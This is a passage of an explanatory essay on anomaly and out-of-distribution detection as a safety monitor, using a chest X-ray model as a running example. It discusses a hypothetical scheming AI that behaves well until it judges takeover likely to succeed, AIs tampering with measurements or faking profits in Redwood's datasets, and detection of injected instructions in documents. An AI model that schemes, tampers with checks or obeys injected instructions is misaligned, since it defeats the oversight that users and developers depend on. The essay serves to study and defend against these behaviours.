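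The best of six practical detection methods consistently did worse than the linear classifier, even on the largest models. Much of the gap closed when the researchers used the unfamiliar photographs to choose which dimensions to measure. This suggests that a broad network makes many useful distinctions but doesn't indicate which ones separate in-scope cases from out-of-scope ones. For example, it might distinguish children from adults and one scanner from another. If every trusted film shows an adult and comes from the same scanner, nothing in the trusted set shows that the patient's age group matters and the scanner doesn't.

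Developers could try to supply the missing knowledge by training the model with an extra class for "anything else". In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it was supposed to recognise. A chest model with knees and hands in its extra class would probably do better on shoulders, but there is little reason to expect it to do better on children's chests.

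A broad model may also be competent at tasks its owner doesn't want it to do. A bank might use a general-purpose language model to answer questions about its own accounts. If a customer asks for a poem, the model probably uses parts that it never needed for questions about accounts, so a mechanistic detector has a good chance of catching the request. But if the customer asks about a rival bank's accounts, the model might use the same parts as it does for an ordinary question. The bank has commercial reasons for refusing that question, and the model need not represent them.

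### Flagging errors instead of novelty

One could stop asking whether a case is familiar and ask only whether the model gets it right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is what a monitor is really for. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs that it answers correctly:

*D_f* = {*x* : *f(x)* = Ω(*x*)},

where Ω(*x*) is the right answer. A perfect monitor would reject every input outside *D_f* and accept every input inside it. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also tie the target to the particular model in use, so that it covers changes in image quality as well as new categories.

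This is a different kind of scope from the one on a product's label. If the model reads a child's film correctly, the film is in *D_f* even though the label excludes children. An ordinary adult film that the model misreads is outside *D_f*, even though the developers meant the model to handle it.

Guérin and colleagues studied how well novelty detection works as a substitute for error detection. They used three collections of small photographs and digits as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained new categories, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three contained adversarial images. They tested two networks on each of the 27 pairings.

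They first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. In most of the 18 tests with new categories, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. It missed more with altered and adversarial images.

The 7% figure depends heavily on how many cases are unfamiliar. One of the networks was 93.7% accurate on ordinary test images, so it would get 630 out of 10,000 wrong. With another 10,000 images from new categories, all of which it must get wrong, a perfect novelty detector would catch 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 such images, it would catch 100 of 730, or about 14%. A clinic where nearly every film is ordinary would be closer to the second case.

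The perfect novelty detector would also have rejected correct answers. When the researchers brightened the images by the amount used in their tests, that network still gave the right answer for 55.2% of them, but the detector would have flagged every image. The same problem arises with the new scanner.

The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, including the box monitor from *Outside the Box*. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar images. They also improved a simple version of the box monitor by leaving out training images the network had misclassified. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its flags were still correct.

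To measure performance on this second target, developers need correct answers for some excluded cases, such as children's films that a radiologist has labelled. They don't need these answers while the model is in use, since the monitors in these experiments learned only from the training data. But mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work without examples of excluded cases, and this test requires them. Developers would also have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the model, because its errors would change.

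Whoever defines Ω also has to decide what the right answer is for cases outside the task. Guérin and colleagues count every answer about a new category as wrong, because the correct category isn't among the network's options. A chest model that gives a shoulder film a low pneumonia score is harder to judge. The patient may not have pneumonia, but the film can't show that. Deciding whether the low score counts as correct also determines whether shoulder films are in scope.

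Changing the target doesn't give the detector any more information, either. If the model processes a healthy shadow in a child's chest exactly as it processes pneumonia in an adult, nothing inside the network shows which score is wrong. The detector could catch the error only with information from outside the network, such as the patient's date of birth or a laboratory test.

### When the usual reason is the problem

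The same difficulty could arise with an AI's aims. ARC imagines a network that developers trained to predict videos, but which chooses whatever output it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive. Once in use, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. ARC expects both behaviours to involve the same parts of the network, but hopes that different mechanisms explain why the outputs vary.

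If so, the test would work as it does for a film scored from lettering. On the trusted set, the network's beliefs about the video explain all the variation in its output. A deliberate distortion would add variation that those beliefs don't explain, so the detector would flag the case.

But every output fits another description equally well, namely that the network chose whatever would lead to the most paperclips. Under that description, the rebellion happens for the usual reason. The former ARC researcher who doubted that a detector could accept the nanobot battle has the same doubt here. A scheming AI always does whatever is most useful for gaining power in the long run, and until the end that means behaving well. It may also have done small harmful things in training that nobody noticed, in which case the final betrayal is not entirely new. The researcher thinks there may be a way to tell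 these cases apart without too many false alarms, but never understood why ARC believes there must be one.

The essay *Deep Deceptiveness* raises the further concern that an AI may not need special machinery for deception. If deceiving people would advance the AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is generally good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit this one too, even if no single step in its reasoning looks deceptive.

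This resembles the child's film, which is out of scope because of a fact about the patient. But the detector is more likely to catch the scheming AI, because an AI that waits for the right moment to take over presumably has to represent whether that moment has come, while a chest model can score a child's film without representing the child's age.

Jenner relies on this when he considers the problem. He accepts that the AI behaves well and attempts a takeover for the same reason, which is to pursue its own goals. But he thinks an explanation should also include why the AI thinks this particular output serves those goals. During training, good behaviour serves them because the AI believes it can't yet succeed in taking over. During the takeover it believes it can, and Jenner hopes that any sufficiently good explanation would have to include that belief.

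This rules out the broadest description, "the AI does whatever serves its goals", because that doesn't predict good behaviour unless we also specify what the AI believes. Suppose that on the trusted set the AI always puts its chance of a successful takeover below 2%, and that it would attempt one at 50%. The explanation of its good behaviour relies on that estimate staying below 50%, so it fails when the estimate reaches 60%, just as the explanation for the AI that checks the date fails on day 50.

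The same standard would also flag an honest AI that builds its first wall when a robber comes. A good explanation of why it never built one before must mention its belief that no robber was coming, just as a good explanation of the schemer's behaviour must mention its belief about takeovers. To accept the wall but flag the takeover, someone has to decide which beliefs may change. So Jenner's answer shows that "it served the AI's goals" is too coarse an explanation, but not how much detail is enough.

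Even if the detector works as Jenner hopes, the trusted set in this scenario consists of the behaviour of an AI that is already scheming but hasn't yet had an opportunity to act on it. Jenner finds this scary, and says that people would need to be highly confident in anomaly detection to rely on it as their only defence here.

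## What the trusted examples must already contain

A detector can be no better than its trusted set. Jenner and his collaborators treat the model's behaviour on that set as normal "by assumption", so developers have to make sure the assumption holds. For a chest X-ray model, they have to establish that the trusted films are in scope and that the model rarely scored them for bad reasons. The set also needs to cover the ways the model normally handles in-scope films, or the detector will flag harmless ones.

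### Certifying the cases

Developers can settle most questions about scope from hospital records, if the records are correct. The model's reasons are harder to check. Suppose the developers want fewer than 1% of the trusted scores to have bad reasons behind them, roughly what ARC's rule requires at ε = 1%, and can somehow find out why the model gave any particular score. They examine 300 random films and find no bad reasons. If the true share were 1%, the probability of finding none would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they can be fairly confident that the share is lower.

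Three hundred films are few enough to check, but somebody still has to find the reasons for the model's scores. The developers could cover the lettering on each film and see whether the score changes, but that only tests for a shortcut they have already thought of. A model that responds to the edge of a hospital bed would pass. So they need either a list of suspicious mechanisms, which is a partial model of the excluded cases, or interpretability tools good enough to explain a few hundred scores. Some detectors can tolerate a little contamination in the trusted set, as functional attribution did when 5% of its trusted images contained the trigger, but its accuracy fell.

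The trusted set should include difficult films that the model was meant to read, as well as the clearest cases, such as sharp films with obvious pneumonia and no lettering. A set of only clear cases is cleaner, but a detector that relies on it may flag the difficult films.

### Mechanisms that appear only once

The Good–Turing estimate gives an idea of how much a trusted set has left out. Suppose it contains 10,000 films and 200 mechanisms appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next in-scope film uses a mechanism never seen before is

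200 / 10,000 = 2%.

We can see why by taking out one film at a time and checking whether its mechanism appears among the other 9,999. It doesn't for 200 of the films, or 2%. A detector that flags every new mechanism would therefore raise a false alarm on about 2% of in-scope films.

The estimate is reasonably accurate with 10,000 films. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case mean squared error is at most about 0.617/*n* for *n* examples, so the typical error here is no more than 0.8 percentage points.

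That is good enough for planning a clinic's workload but not for ruling out something rare. Suppose only one mechanism is rare, and it handles one film in 20,000. The trusted set would miss it about 61% of the time. When that happened, the estimate would be zero if every other mechanism appeared at least twice. The absolute error would be only 1 in 20,000, but the estimate would have missed the entire risk. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) states that, without assumptions about the source, no method can guarantee that the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 as the sample grows.

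Collecting more trusted films reduces the number of missing mechanisms, but slowly. A mechanism that handles one film in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 trusted films, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 films. A network with many small heuristics might have thousands of mechanisms this rare.

The calculation also assumes that developers can count mechanisms, which nobody yet knows how to do for a real network. A version of the estimate in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) needs only a distance between examples. It counts the examples farther than some radius *r* from all the others and divides by the total number of examples. Developers could apply this to activations or attributions, but they would have to choose *r*, which amounts to deciding how finely to describe a mechanism. If *r* is very small, every film stands alone and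 the estimate is 100%, while if it is very large, no film does and the estimate is zero.

Finally, the new films must come from the same source as the trusted ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the estimate to study why language models make up facts, and its error bounds apply to independent draws from one fixed distribution. If all 10,000 films came from one scanner, the 2% figure applies only to that scanner. If the hospital installs another, the true figure could be anything up to 100%, and nothing in the trusted set would show this. Ten thousand films from one week also provide less information than 10,000 independent films, because the same patients and staff appear repeatedly.

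### One harmful case in ten thousand

Even a small rate of false alarms becomes a serious problem when harmful cases are rare. Suppose a system handles a million cases, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises

0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094 flags.

Only 95 of these flags are correct, fewer than one in a hundred, and five harmful cases go unflagged. Reviewers who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours to find the 95.

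The detector is still useful, since a flagged case is about 94 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. But for half the flags to be correct, the developers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 and have enough trusted cases to show that they had done so. The last column gives the number of fresh trusted cases the detector would have to check without a false alarm for the developers to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is no higher than the rate in the first column.

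| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million cases | Share of flags that are right | Fresh trusted cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 30,000 |

The detector built by Lyons Keenan and colleagues needs only a small trusted set to compare new cases with. Checking that its false-alarm rate is low enough to be useful when harm is rare could take thousands more trusted cases.

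The Good–Turing estimate implies that the trusted set must also contain few films whose mechanism appears in no other film. If 2% of its films have such a mechanism, a detector that flags every new mechanism would produce about 20,000 false alarms in a million cases. To get down to 100, only about one film in 10,000 could have a mechanism of its own. Developers could whitelist harmless mechanisms as they turn up, but they would still have many false alarms to review in the first million cases.

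AUROC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on how common the anomalies are. In Redwood Research's test data on measurement tampering, 40% of the diamond programs successfully tampered with the measurements. A detector with a good AUROC on that data could still be wrong about nearly every flag it raised in ordinary use.

### Easy trusted cases and hard untrusted ones

Roger and colleagues, who built those datasets in 2023, deliberately kept the trusted cases easy. They wrote all the templates for the protector's and the robber's actions, and none of the 29 easy templates can leave the measurements looking right after the diamond is gone. The trusted programs use only these 29, while the untrusted programs also use 76 hard ones. In the dataset of short computer functions, the trusted functions are at most four lines long, and the researchers removed any function this short that passed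 some of its tests despite being wrong.

A developer who didn't know the ways to tamper couldn't sort cases this way. But Roger and colleagues have a more natural source of trusted cases in mind. An AI might first learn to imitate people, so people would understand its actions well enough to rule out tampering. Later training might reward it for results, which would make its actions harder to follow. The developers could trust the early cases without knowing the ways to tamper, but those cases would be simpler than the ones they cared about.

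The researchers give two reasons for including no labelled tampering in their trusted sets. First, labelling it would require an additional check to determine the truth, and they want a method that works even if the AI can fool that check too. Second, people may be unable to construct convincing tampering that they understand well enough to label.

The simplest baseline trained a model on the trusted cases to predict whether all the measurements would look right. It relied on the model learning "the diamond is there" rather than "the sensors report a diamond", but the two always agree on the trusted set, so the data doesn't favour either. Another baseline trained a model on trusted and untrusted cases together and relied on it being less confident when something odd was going on. A third froze the second baseline's model and fitted a new probe to its activations using only the trusted cases.

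On the stories about AIs with profit targets, probes fitted to the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they rated fake successes above real ones. The trusted stories were simple, while the untrusted ones deliberately included AIs that made real profits by hacking or forgery. These methods sound like tampering, which may have misled the probes. A probe trained with the true answers was close to perfect on the same stories, so the model contained the needed information, but the probes fitted to the trusted set relied on the wrong part of the model.

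In "dirtiness probing", the technique most like anomaly detection, Roger and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones where the measurements looked right. Real and fake successes in the untrusted set are both unfamiliar, but the fake ones might be more so. The technique beat the simple baselines on three of the four datasets and failed on the functions. The paper is inconsistent about how close the best methods came to the ceiling on the diamond programs. None came close according to the text, but four did according to the summary table.

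The models were small even for 2023, with at most seven billion weights. In 2024, Jenner and his collaborators reported that Redwood had no concrete plans for follow-up work. They wanted harder tasks of this kind, with strong reasons to believe the tasks were solvable, so that a failure would count against the methods.

### Showing the detector some excluded cases

Developers who can get examples of what they want to exclude will usually do better to use them. Jenner and his collaborators accept that in practice developers may have failed tampering attempts, a few real anomalies, or fake ones to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering even if they couldn't fool every sensor at once. A detector trained on some excluded cases must then also recognise others.

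One encouraging result comes from language models that read documents for a user. A web page or email may contain its own instructions, such as a request to forward private messages, and the model may follow them. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) call this "task drift". They record a model's activations at the last word of the user's request and again after the model has read the document, then give the difference to a linear classifier.

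This gives each case its own small reference, the state of the model just before it read the document, so nobody has to collect examples of every task users might set. But the classifier needs labelled examples of clean and poisoned documents to learn which differences matter. The injected instructions in training were harmless, mostly trivia questions and ordinary language tasks. The test added programming tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), none of which the classifier had seen. With a suitable layer, the classifier scored above 0.99 on all six language models.

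It did less well on a private collection of about 13,000 examples with very long documents, several languages, unusual encodings and subtler wording.

| Detector | AUROC on the researchers' own test | AUROC on the private collection |
|---|---|---|
| Activation classifier | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| Activation classifier, retrained on similar data | – | 0.989 |
| Prompt Shields (a commercial text classifier) | 0.988 | 0.959 |
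| Prompt Guard (an openly available text classifier) | 0.974 | 0.728 |

Prompt Shields was trained on data resembling the private collection, so the fairest comparison is with the retrained classifier, which outperformed Prompt Shields. The fall to 0.934 and the recovery after retraining suggest that labelled examples generalise well to new kinds of instruction but less well to new kinds of document.

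In another test, the poisoned documents told the model to answer a question, while the clean ones included the same question and its answer in the prose. For Phi-3, a small model, activations from an early layer separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.577, and those from a later layer with 0.997. This suggests that the later activations reflect how the model processes the sentence and not just its topic, though the wording also differed. The activations shifted about as much when the model didn't follow the injected instruction as when it did. The classifier therefore detects that the model has recognised an instruction, but not whether it produced its answer in an unusual way.

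Task drift is also an unusually convenient kind of excluded case because every example contains an instruction where there should be none. Abdelnabi and colleagues count any such instruction as a violation, even a harmless one, so they could supply one general rule instead of a list. Children's films, shoulder films and films with inverted colours have no comparable feature in common, so training on some of them is much less likely to help a detector recognise the rest. The method also treats the user's own request as trusted, so a customer asking a bank's assistant for a poem would not count as drift.

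### When anything could lie outside

Whether a detector can do without any knowledge of the excluded cases is partly a mathematical question. Fang, Li and colleagues posed it in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). A learning algorithm sees only in-scope examples and has to produce a detector *h*. If a share α of future cases are excluded ones, the detector's risk is

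*R*_α(*h*) = (1 − α) *R*_in(*h*) + α *R*_out(*h*),

where *R*_in is, in the simplest version, the share of in-scope cases it rejects and *R*_out the share of excluded cases it accepts. The problem is *learnable* if, given enough examples, one algorithm gets close to the lowest possible risk in every situation that the developers consider possible.

If the developers rule nothing out, the problem is not learnable for any useful family of detectors. The difficulty arises when some excluded cases look just like in-scope ones. Suppose adults and minors are indistinguishable in films of patients around the age of 18, and these films make up 10% of the in-scope films and 20% of the excluded ones. If α is the fraction of all films that are excluded, accepting this group adds 0.2α to the risk, while rejecting it adds 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is therefore better only if α is less than a third. The trusted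 films contain no information about α, so no number of them can settle whether to accept the group.

Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. If two kinds of excluded case resemble different groups of in-scope films, the best ranking for catching one kind can be wrong for the other.

The difficulty generally remains even when excluded cases never coincide with in-scope ones. The theorem covers any family of detectors that has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), includes, for any given input, a detector that flags it, and sets no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. Ordinary neural networks meet these conditions unless the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital X-rays is finite, but an image of a million pixels with 256 shades of grey has 256^1,000,000 possible versions, so this exception is of no practical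 use.

Any trusted set leaves gaps. A film that falls in a gap might be an ordinary one that hadn't turned up yet or something the model should refuse, and the trusted films would be the same in either case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that this problem remains even if the detector can use as many examples as each situation requires.

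One sufficient assumption is that every excluded case lies more than some known distance τ from every in-scope case. The detector can then accept a new case if it is within τ of a trusted example and flag it otherwise. It never accepts an excluded case, and its false alarms become rarer as the trusted set grows. The distance-based version of Good–Turing, with *r* = τ, estimates how many false alarms remain. Covering the in-scope cases could take an enormous number of examples, though. Ten measurements, each divided into ten steps, give ten billion cells, of which real films would probably occupy only a small fraction.

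Garov and Chaudhuri also get positive results if the density of either the in-scope or the excluded cases changes smoothly enough. All these assumptions are much weaker than a list of exclusions, but the ones about a gap or the density of excluded cases are still claims about out-of-scope cases.

The theorem also applies to detectors that look inside the network. Once training is over, the input normally determines the activations, the attributions and the effect of any fixed set of changes to the weights. A detector that uses them is therefore still a rule for accepting some inputs and flagging others, and the theorem applies to such rules however they work. A family of detectors could avoid the theorem's conditions if there were some inputs that none of them could ever flag, but they would then miss any out-of-scope cases among those inputs.

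The assumption that a clear distance separates in-scope and excluded cases might be more realistic for a network's activations than for pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may separate the two in its activations even if the pixels don't. A network can also bring them closer together, as the small network that Li and colleagues trained did with dogs and cats.

The theorem assumes that the learner has seen only in-scope cases, so it doesn't rule out success with a broadly trained network that has already learned from shoulder films and children's films. But that network's knowledge of out-of-scope cases came from its earlier training data. The designer didn't have to write that knowledge down, but has no guarantee that it covers the cases that matter.

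ARC would define an anomaly by the mechanism the model uses, not by where the input came from, so its detector doesn't have to solve the problem in the theorem. But developers who use the detector to recognise out-of-scope cases still have to assume something about those cases, namely that the model handles them with mechanisms it didn't use on the trusted cases. If the model reads a seventeen-year-old's film the same way it reads an adult's, that assumption is false, and adding more adult films to the trusted set won't make it true.
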